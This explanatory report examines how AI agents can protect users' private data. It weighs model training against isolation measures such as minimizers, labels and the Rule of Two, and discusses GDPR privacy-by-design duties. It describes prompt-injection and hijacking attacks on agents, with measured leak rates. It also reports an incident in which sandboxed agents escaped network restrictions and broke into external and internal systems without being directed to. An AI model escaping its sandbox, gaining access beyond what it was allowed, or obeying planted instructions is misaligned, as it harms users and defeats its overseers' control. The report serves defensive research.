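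Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue for mandatory labels when several people share an agent. In their example, an agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a research group's shared notes. When another user asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals unpublished research. With labels, software could check each note whenever the agent saves or retrieves it.

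### Who draws the lines?

Projects let the user decide where each conversation belongs, which works if the user knows in advance what they will mention. But a question about a work schedule can lead to a remark about therapy, which is then stored in the work project. A classifier can sort individual memories instead, but Hannoon and colleagues found that it sometimes chose the wrong domain. Even a correctly sorted memory could affect an answer in another domain if the topics were closely related. Liu's rule avoids both problems by relying on who was present, but it ignores whether anyone else has a good reason to know.

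Many facts belong in more than one context. A divorce is a legal matter, but it also affects taxes, housing and workplace benefits. A benefits coordinator may need to know that the marriage has ended, but not the case number. One solution is to store a different version of the fact for each context, much as a data firewall generalizes records. The travel memory could contain "needs nut-free meals" while the full allergy history stays in the health memory.

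Several versions of the same information are harder to correct and delete than one. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered detail to delete the saved memory, the chat where they shared it and any other source that contains it. GAAP's disclosure log deals with a similar problem when data comes back from an outside service, but an assistant would also need a log of its own copies.

Summaries make it even harder to keep contexts apart, because no single label fits a paragraph about the user that combines a private fact with a group fact. Liu's system shows such summaries only to the owner. Labels therefore work best when the software keeps facts separate and records where each one came from.

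A fact can also become sensitive only when combined with others. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a third session shows that the code belongs to a counseling program at a particular clinic. Each item looks harmless when the software stores it, so it might reasonably be labeled as visible to anyone. Together, the items reveal where and when the user is getting counseling.

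The researchers built 288 cases of this kind and tested six memory systems with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The later task never required the sensitive fact, and they prompted the model not to volunteer private information. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, the model still stated the full combination in at least two of three answers. When it received the complete conversations instead, it did so in 22.9% of cases. The memory systems may have helped partly by losing some clues, since the one with the lowest rate supplied all the necessary details in only 60.2% of runs.

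## Can trained behavior satisfy the legal duty of privacy by design?

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires a company that runs an assistant for people in the EU to limit what it does with their data and to build data protection into its systems from the start. The GDPR predates AI agents, and its text neither accepts nor rules out a model's training as a way to comply.

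Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including retrieving, consulting and disclosing it. An agent therefore processes a medication list as soon as it reads the list into its context window, even if it never mentions the medications.

### What the regulation requires

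| Provision | Duty | For an agent that books a table |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Use only the data the purpose requires, and be able to demonstrate compliance | The company can explain why the agent uses a phone number and show how it leaves out bank details |
| Article 25(1) | Build in appropriate technical and organizational measures that put the data protection principles into effect | The company chooses safeguards before launch and maintains them afterward |
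| Article 25(2) | By default, process only the data necessary for each specific purpose | With the original settings, a booking uses only booking data |
| Article 32 | Provide security appropriate to the risk | The company protects the data against attacks such as prompt injection, and tests that protection regularly |

Article 25(1) requires "appropriate" measures, not perfect ones. In choosing them, the controller may consider the state of the art, the cost, the circumstances and purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the risks to people are. The only technique it names, as an example, is pseudonymization, which replaces identifying details with codes. Article 25(2) also requires "appropriate" measures but does not mention cost or the state of the art. It applies to how much data the controller collects, how extensively the controller processes it, how long it is stored,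 and who can access it.

Article 32 binds both controllers and the processors that handle data on their behalf. ISW Legal's *Article 32 Security of processing* lists encryption, access control, backups and testing as examples of suitable measures. Fines for breaching Article 25 or 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for breaching the principles in Article 5.

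The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, has not changed any of this, because it is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiations on the final text could begin. White's summary covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but not Articles 25 or 32. The final law could still affect them, since a compromise text that the Council discussed in June amended fourteen of the GDPR's articles.

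### What makes a measure effective?

The most detailed official interpretation of Article 25 is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, so its guidelines give a good idea of how regulators will apply the article, but they do not bind the courts.

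The EDPB treats effectiveness as the core of the duty. A measure must produce the intended result in the particular processing for which the controller uses it. No specific measure is compulsory, and suitable ones range from advanced technology to basic staff training. Measures should be robust, and the controller should be able to add more if the risk grows.

The controller must also document its measures and be able to show that they work. It can use performance indicators, such as the false positive and false negative rates the EDPB mentions. For an agent, the obvious indicators are its leak rate and the share of legitimate requests it refuses. The controller may instead explain why it considers its measures effective.

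"State of the art" refers to technology available on the market. A footnote to the guidelines, drawing on a 1978 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, places it between current scientific knowledge and generally accepted practice. Research prototypes such as GAAP and FlowSeal may therefore not qualify yet, while ordinary access controls clearly do. The standard also changes over time, so a company that tested its agent's discretion in 2024 can't rely on that result indefinitely, because both attacks and available defenses have improved.

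A controller can consider cost when choosing measures, but cost doesn't excuse a lack of effective ones. The EDPB defines cost as resources in general, including time and staff. It is unclear whether this definition also covers the tasks that an isolated agent fails to complete.

### The case that training can count

The law doesn't require a specific technology, so a company can argue that a model's training is a technical measure like any other. The guidelines' reference to staff training supports this argument. If teaching a receptionist to keep medical records confidential counts as a measure, teaching a model to do so plausibly does too. The company can also document measured results, such as the gains from the instructor model that Wen and colleagues trained.

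However, the EDPB also expects organizations to match each employee's access to their role. A clinic that let every receptionist open every patient's chart would not meet this expectation, however well it trained them. The comparison with staff therefore supports training as one measure among several, but gives little support for relying on it alone.

Training can also reduce leaks without protecting data effectively. Three of the four small models in Microsoft's tests still leaked about a third of the time after reinforcement learning, and a company would struggle to argue that a safeguard that fails that often produces its intended result. Neither the GDPR nor the guidelines set an acceptable leak rate.

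Regulators may tolerate some failures. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the GDPR's principles appear absolute as written, but even good governance can only reduce risk. Regulators therefore find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. The paper calls this standard "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but less strict than an absolute duty.

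Reed and colleagues also suggest that where a law sets an open-ended standard, an AI system should perform at least as well as a human in the same situation. The requirement to take "appropriate" measures is arguably such a standard, and a well-trained agent might meet it. To prove that its agent does, a company would need to know how often human assistants leak data on the same tasks.

### Does reading everything already break the rule?

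One argument against relying on training is that an agent can process unnecessary data without disclosing it. If the software loads a user's whole data store to book a table, it has processed medication and bank details that the booking didn't require, even if the model never reveals them. A minimizer or a narrow lookup avoids this problem, while training mainly affects what the model does with data it already has.

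This holds best when the agent loads everything. Many agents look records up one at a time, and developers can train them to look up fewer. An agent that could open the medication list but never does has not consulted it. But Article 25(2) covers access as well as use, so the company would still have to explain why the agent needed permission to open the list.

Taken literally, the premise would also rule out some forms of isolation. AirGapAgent's minimizer has access to the whole store, and FlowSeal's checker reads the protected records to recognize them. Their designers could answer that selecting and protecting data are separate purposes that require reading it. But a company with a trained agent could make the same argument, since its model reads the records to decide what to share.

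The cases differ in whether a less intrusive method would work. If software can fetch a name, a phone number and an allergy from three labeled fields, the agent doesn't need to read the other fields. But if an aid worker's household records mix ration details with medical notes, something has to read both to separate them. The premise is therefore strong for structured data but weak for mixed documents.

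The GDPR requires specified and explicit purposes, and the EDPB expects controllers to set them in advance. Even if a company tried to avoid the issue by defining its agent's purpose as "helping the user with anything", that broad description would not easily make a medication list necessary for a restaurant booking.

### Can a company demonstrate how a model behaves?

Critics of training also argue that a company can't demonstrate compliance if it can't predict its model's behavior. This is too strong, because the guidelines accept measured error rates as evidence. The difficulty is in how much a measurement proves. If an agent passes n independent tests without a leak, then at 95% confidence:

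highest plausible leak rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent that leaks no data in 3,000 tests could still have a leak rate as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million bookings a month would leak data in about 1,000 of them. The 0.1% limit applies only to bookings like those in the test, and a manipulative third party will look for other kinds. Leak rates also vary between agent frameworks, so a developer's published benchmark is poor evidence about another company's product.

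Isolation is easier to demonstrate than trained discretion, but only in part. An auditor can read a gate's code and confirm that it never gives the agent bank details, but can't tell from the code whether the policy it enforces is right.

The duty to demonstrate compliance also conflicts with companies' incentives. Reed and colleagues observe that close monitoring creates evidence a regulator can use against a company, while minimal monitoring lets it claim ignorance. That claim is weak under Article 5 because the controller must demonstrate compliance, and a company that has never measured its agent's leak rate has little evidence to offer.

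### Is broad access by default a breach in itself?

Article 25(2) forbids making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. This prohibition fits a social media profile that is public by default, but it doesn't fit an agent very well, since the model is not a person and a restaurant is a single, known recipient.

The article's general rule, which limits default processing to what each purpose requires, is more relevant. The EDPB also says controllers should restrict access according to need at every stage of processing. An assistant that connects to a user's email, calendar and health records on installation, and searches all of them for every task, seems hard to reconcile with that rule, however discreet the model is.

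The answer is less clear if the user connects the accounts, because the broad access is then no longer simply the company's default. But a user who connects health records to get prescription reminders has not obviously agreed to let the agent read them when it books a table. A company could make access specific to each task and let the user turn on broader access.

Withholding too much can also count against a company. The EDPB says people who need personal data should be able to get it when necessary, for example in critical situations. FlowSeal released only 32.7% of the information that data owners were willing to share, which is a failure if a specialist is waiting for a medication list.

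Under the current text, training alone is a weak basis for compliance wherever a company could keep unnecessary data away from the model at low cost. It is a stronger basis where the agent legitimately needs a mixed document and must judge which parts to pass on.

### What authorities have said about agents

The Spanish data protection authority has gone into the most detail, in the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The February 2026 guide is for organizations that use agents to process personal data, and doesn't cover household use. It lists measures they could adopt, and many are forms of isolation:

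- policies on which of the organization's information an agent can access
- filters on the data that flows to and from the agent
- separate compartments in the agent's memory, with strict limits on how long it keeps data
- fixed formats for the values an agent passes to its tools

The guide treats memory without compartments as a separate threat and adopts the "Rule of Two", which limits the risky capabilities that one agent may combine. It also lists "calibration and alignment controls", so the AEPD appears to see a role for the model's behavior alongside these limits. The guide warns organizations against rejecting agents irrationally or accepting them uncritically. As guidance, it does not create new legal duties.

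In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) stressed that organizations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. The report discusses how the technology may develop and isn't formal guidance on how to comply.

In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts. It advised against running such agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. This advice amounts to the simplest kind of isolation, but a warning about one type of insecure software doesn't establish what Article 25 requires of every agent.

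### Two cases that do not settle the question

Reed and colleagues take a firmer position, arguing that an organization must use technical means to stop an agent from going beyond what the controller expects, not just have policies for reviewing its decisions. They say authorities have already held that deploying an AI without such restrictions breaches the controller's duty, but neither of the two cases they cite supports this. Such a ruling would put a company that relied on training alone at serious legal risk.

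In October 2023, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users of My AI, its Snapchat chatbot, before launching it. Snap then wrote a fifth version of its assessment, with much more detail on how the chatbot used data and on the risks to teenagers. In its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the ICO accepted this version and concluded that it had no grounds for an enforcement notice. The decision covers only the duties to assess risks and consult the regulator under Articles 35 and 36 of the UK GDPR, and it expressly makes no findings on Snap's wider compliance.

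Snap's chatbot, My AI, used both approaches. Snap gave the model written guidelines on how to respond, and separate software checked its output against a list of terms before users saw it. The ICO described these safeguards but didn't rule on whether either would satisfy Article 25.

The other case is a €35.3 million fine against the clothing company H&M. According to the Hamburg regulator's press release, *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (EDPB, 2020), managers at a service center in Nuremberg questioned employees after vacations and sick leave and recorded details such as diagnoses, family problems and religious beliefs. Up to 50 other managers could read some of the notes, and a configuration error later exposed the data to the whole company for several hours. People collected the information, and the release doesn't mention AI. The case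 illustrates the harm that broad access to stored data can do, but not how to restrict an autonomous system.

The paper's conclusion may still be right. The paper also relies on the work of Ann Cavoukian, who developed privacy by design and held that privacy has to be part of a system's architecture. Her view is scholarly opinion, though, not a ruling. Other scholars doubt that Article 25 has much force. Bygrave argued in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) that the article lacks the incentives to get developers to "hardwire" privacy into their systems.

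British law also leaves the question open. The UK kept the wording of Article 25(1) after it left the EU, according to the official text, *Article 25 Data protection by design and by default*. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, online services that children are likely to use must also consider children's need for extra protection.

### Who is responsible?

The user of an agent, the company that offers it, and the company that trained its model are often different parties. Their legal roles depend on who decides the purposes and means of processing personal data.

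| Situation | Likely controller | Position of the others |
|---|---|---|
| A private person books dinner through a company's assistant | The company that offers the assistant | The user is normally exempt, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity |
| A clinic uses an agent to answer patients | The clinic | The agent's vendor and the model's provider are usually processors |
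| A model provider uses conversations to train its own models | The provider, for that use | The company that supplied the conversations answers for sharing them |
| A restaurant receives a guest's details | The restaurant, for the data it receives | The assistant's company answers for sending them |

Snap's My AI chatbot, for example, ran on a model from OpenAI, and Snap passed it each user's message along with earlier messages, the user's approximate location and whether they were under 18. The ICO nevertheless concluded that Snap was the sole controller.

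A controller can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent acted on its own. Reed and colleagues reason that choosing to use an autonomous system is itself a decision about how to process data. The controller is also responsible for the processors it uses. It can't shift all responsibility to the user or a human supervisor either, which the AEPD lists as a threat. A permission prompt that people approve by habit would therefore be a poor defense.

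The company best placed to improve a model's discretion may have no duty under Article 25 to do so. The article applies to controllers, and the GDPR only encourages software producers to help them comply. Reed and colleagues describe the result as a mismatch between knowledge and control. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Customers know that, but they often can't see the weaknesses, partly because developers keep such information confidential.

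A clinic that buys an agent can't retrain the model or inspect how the developer trained it. It can ask for test results in the contract and run its own tests. The EDPB also expects the clinic to assess the risks of third-party software and turn off functions that don't suit its purposes. Above all, the clinic can decide which records the agent receives, which is the measure it can most easily explain and document without the developer's help.

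## What does each layer add when training and isolation are combined?

Isolation limits which data an agent can leak, and discretion determines how much of that data it discloses. A booking agent that never receives the user's diagnosis can't disclose it, even if the model is fooled. But the agent needs to know about the user's peanut allergy, and once a gate lets that through, the model determines whether the agent just asks the restaurant for no peanuts or also describes the user's last hospital stay. FlowSeal checks every outgoing message, but its leak rate still rose from 0.5% to 8.8% of items when researchers removed the prompt that guided the agent.

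### A two-factor model

As with AirGapAgent, an agent loses a protected item only if the item is within its reach and the model then gives it up:

chance of loss = chance that the item is reachable × chance that the model discloses a reachable item

The hijacking experiment by Bagdasarian and colleagues provides a test of this. The ordinary agent disclosed about 67% of protected items, and the minimizer passed on about 10%. If the model discloses the items it receives from the minimizer at the same 67% rate, the isolated agent should disclose 10% × 67% = 6.7%, and it disclosed 6.8%.

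Now suppose that training cuts the model's disclosure rate under the same attack to 2%.

| Protection | Reachable | Disclosed if reachable | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Minimizer alone | 10% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Training alone | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Both | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

In this example, training alone protects more items than the minimizer alone against a single attempt, but repeated attempts can reverse that. If a third party makes 20 independent attempts at each item, a 2% chance of disclosure per attempt becomes 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The agent with training alone then loses about 33% of protected items, while the agent with both layers loses about 3.3%, because only 10% of the items are within its reach. With unlimited attempts, the first agent could lose every item, and the second could lose at most that 10%.

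### When both layers make the same mistake

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the layers fail independently. They may not, because the items that a minimizer wrongly passes on may be the ones the model also misjudges.

The same experiment contains evidence that the two layers' errors overlap. Without manipulation, the ordinary agent disclosed 11.5% of protected items, and the minimizer let through 10.4%. If these errors were independent, AirGapAgent would have disclosed about 1.2%, but it disclosed 3.2%, nearly three times as much. Gemini Ultra did both jobs and was prompted with almost the same question about each item, so the overlap is not surprising. Under hijacking, the overlap mattered less because the agent disclosed most of the data it held anyway.

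The averages also hide large differences between kinds of data. Under hijacking, 13% of phone numbers reached the conversational model when they shouldn't have, and it disclosed all of them. Exercise hours got through 60% of the time, but the model disclosed them in only about 13% of those cases.

A vague task description weakens both layers. When AirGapAgent was given only the task's domain instead of the full description, its minimizer let through more protected items, and its conversational model disclosed a larger share of the protected items it held (73%, compared with 31%).

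If the overlap were as large as in the test without manipulation, the combined loss in the example above would be about 0.5% instead of 0.2%. In the worst case, the minimizer lets through every item that the trained model would disclose, and the combined loss is 2%, the same as with training alone. A developer can reduce the overlap by using a different model as the minimizer, or by excluding the most sensitive data with a fixed rule that involves no model.

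Combining layers also increases wrongful refusals. If the minimizer lets through 95% of the items a restaurant should have, and the model lets through 95% of those, the restaurant receives about 90%.

### The Rule of Two

Developers need a way to decide when one layer is not enough. A widely used rule of thumb comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under *The Rule Of 2*, programmers should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, a programming language that allows memory errors, and high privilege. The rule dates from 2019, according to Willison, in *Chromium Docs*.

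A browser has to open images from strangers, and image formats are so complex that the code for reading them often has bugs. A programmer can write that code in a safer language or run it in a sandbox with few privileges. The sandboxed code can also convert the image into a simple grid of pixels before a more privileged program touches it, much as Abdelnabi and colleagues convert a company's messages into a fixed format. Chromium's developers acknowledge that some of its older code still uses neither a safer language nor a sandbox.

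Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the idea to agents. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta says the rule is necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Chromium's programmers can already switch to a safe language, but agent developers have no comparably safe model to switch to, so Meta's version in effect treats every model as unsafe.

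The booking agent has all three properties, since it reads the restaurant's messages, holds the user's data and sends replies. It can comply by giving up any one of them.

| Property given up | How the agent would work | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A | It fills in a booking form, and software returns only "confirmed" or "full" | The agent can't answer the restaurant's questions |
| B | It asks about free tables without knowing who the user is | The user has to enter their own details |
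| C | It drafts messages and the user approves them | The user has to read every message |

Meta chooses the third option for its example travel assistant and has the user confirm every reservation and deposit. It also stops the assistant from visiting web addresses the assistant composed itself, since an address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. The booking agent could search websites for restaurants without any user data, then start a fresh session that has the data but none of the text from those websites.

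*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) objected that Meta's diagram of the rule marked the combination of A and C as safe. An attacker could still do harm by hijacking an agent that has no private data, for example to make dozens of false bookings at a rival restaurant. Willison added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

A larger gap for privacy is that the rule addresses attacks, but agents also overshare without being attacked. An agent with only B and C satisfies the rule even if its first message to the restaurant lists the user's medications. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning blindly. The rule also treats a phone number and a diagnosis alike, so an agent still has property B after a minimizer withholds the diagnosis, even though the possible harm is much smaller.

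The AEPD uses the rule as a minimum. It notes that the rule concerns only cybersecurity and that organizations still have to limit the data they process. Its version counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions. Otherwise, an attacker could plant an instruction in one session and have it take effect in another.

### A better model makes isolation cheaper

Training can also reduce the cost of isolation. The model in FIDES doesn't know the information-flow rules that the software enforces, so it may open a variable unnecessarily and then find that it can no longer send a message. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia to avoid this. The same software enforces the same rules, but the model can plan around them:

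1. Tool descriptions state which rule applies to each tool, and the model can see the labels on its own context.
2. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and list the tool calls it expects to make afterward.
3. The model can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which makes it count as trusted.

Endorsement reduces how often the agent has to ask the user for approval. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. However, if the user carelessly endorses an attacker's email, the attacker can direct all ten actions.

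Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier tests made isolation look too expensive. Those tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected one that acted freely. In practice, a cautious developer would make the unprotected agent ask before every consequential action. They therefore measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals:

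completion at k = tasks completed with k or fewer approvals ÷ all tasks

The table shows results on AgentDojo for k = 0, along with the total number of approvals each protected agent needed when approvals were unlimited.

| Model | Ordinary agent, k = 0 | FIDES, k = 0 | Prudentia, k = 0 | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
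| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without asking for approval, about as many as the ordinary agent completed with unlimited approvals (72.3%). Allowing one approval per task raised Prudentia's figure to 79.5%. GPT-4o, the oldest and weakest planner of the four, did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 added 30 percentage points to Prudentia's score but only 7 to FIDES's, so a better model helps most when it can take the rules into account.

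Isolation can help an agent finish its task during an attack. On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, an ordinary agent running on o3-mini followed planted instructions in 61.1% of the Reddit cases and completed 25.0% of its tasks. Prudentia completed 58.3%, with no successful attacks and no approvals. These tasks were easy to isolate because the agent only had to comment on or upvote a post and never needed to read what strangers had written.

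Because of its extra planning, Prudentia with GPT-4o cost about two to two and a half times as much per task as FIDES, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this. In their counts, they also assumed that users approve every step of a successful task and stop every attack, which real users often fail to do.

### Must the boundary be deterministic?

A deterministic boundary applies a fixed rule and gives the same answer however persuasive the request is. Bhattarai and Vu hold that agents with access to anything important need one, and make three claims:

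1. Training alone can't guarantee that a model will separate commands from data, because an attacker can imitate any marker in the text.
2. Secure authorization therefore requires a check outside the model.
3. Such a check is sufficient to stop forbidden actions, provided that it covers every tool and contains no language model.

Bhattarai and Vu support the first claim with a theorem that any learned filter has some text that will fool it "with non-zero probability". Their proof is only a sketch, and it largely assumes that an attacker can always find text the filter misclassifies. Even if the theorem holds, the probability could be tiny. They accept that training can reduce successful attacks and that not every system will be compromised, but they argue that training can't guarantee protection.

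The third claim, too, covers only authorization, meaning what an agent is permitted to do, which Bhattarai and Vu distinguish from safety in general. If the policy lets the agent email the restaurant about an allergy, the check won't stop it from sending ten years of allergy test results under the same permission. Bhattarai and Vu aim to keep the loss in task success below 10% but report no test of their design. GAAP's task success fell by more than that on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

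*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches a similar conclusion but gives training a larger role. It grants that a robust model "can reduce the burden on defenses", as long as security doesn't depend on the model alone. It also points out that if a developer narrows an explicit, correctly enforced policy, everything the policy blocked before remains blocked. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, since fixing one weakness may create another.

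*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also considers the objection that a capable agent will break out of its confinement. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. They used the service to get around network restrictions, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper attributes the escape to incomplete isolation, because the package service could send requests that the agents themselves could not.

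That diagnosis is reasonable, but the incident is also an argument for training. The two-factor model treats the reachable share as fixed, but an agent that looks for holes in its sandbox can increase that share. Training a model not to look for holes therefore protects the sandbox as well as the data inside it.

Major developers recommend several layers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and asks organizations to enforce limits that still hold when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. In its example, a coding agent reads a planted instruction to disable a security test. The agent can propose the change but has no authority to put it into production.

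Developers rely more on learned judgment for supervision. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Anthropic's Claude Code combines permission rules, an optional sandbox, and a model that assesses actions. Users who leave the sandbox off depend on the rules and the model. Meta currently prefers ordinary software limits and human approval, but it is researching whether "oversight agents" could handle approvals instead, because some background tasks can't wait for a person.

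The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a model can be the final check. The case for allowing it is strongest when people would approve requests carelessly and a written rule would block too much. But an oversight agent that reads the third party's messages can be deceived, and monitoring that raises an alarm after a diagnosis has been disclosed can't undo the disclosure. OpenAI makes a related point that if an agent reads customers' records and drafts a reply, requiring approval for the reply limits only that message, and the agent may still disclose the records by another route.

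### Choosing protections

How much isolation an agent needs depends on the sensitivity of the data, how open-ended the task is and whether someone can reverse the harm. A developer can work through these in order:

1. **List what the agent can reach.** Include every record, recipient and indirect route, such as web searches, memory and the model's provider. OpenAI suggests also asking what the worst outcome is that the agent could bring about before anyone else has to make a decision.
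2. **Remove what the task never needs.** A fixed rule can keep bank details away from a booking agent at almost no cost.
3. **Ask whether the remaining needs are predictable.** If they are, select the data before the agent contacts anyone. If they aren't, release data step by step, with labels that limit who can receive it.
4. **Separate reversible harm from irreversible harm.** The agent can make a booking that the user can cancel, with monitoring to catch mistakes. For sensitive disclosures, the check has to come before the message leaves.
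5. **Apply the Rule of Two to what is left.** If the agent still has all three properties, remove one or require approval for specific actions.
6. **Test the layers together.** Measure how often protected items get through both, with and without manipulation, and how often the agent withholds something it should share.

The table applies this to several kinds of data.

| Data | Task | Can the harm be reversed? | Suitable protection |
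|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for a window table | Any | There is little to reverse | Training and monitoring |
| Phone number and allergy | Booking a table | Partly | A minimizer and a fixed recipient, with the model choosing the wording |
| Card number | Paying a deposit | Mostly, since the bank can replace the card | Software that enters the number after the user approves, without showing it to the model |
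| Diagnosis | Booking a table | No | No access |
| Diagnosis | Arranging medical care | No | Labels, approval for each new recipient, and a well-trained model to decide what to propose |

An extra layer is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. In the earlier example, 1,000 attempts to extract protected items would succeed 20 times against training alone and twice against both layers, if the layers' mistakes were independent. AirGapAgent's minimizer lowered utility by 7.7 percentage points, or about 77 more failures in every 1,000 legitimate requests. Many users would accept those failures to protect a diagnosis, but few would accept them to hide which table they like.
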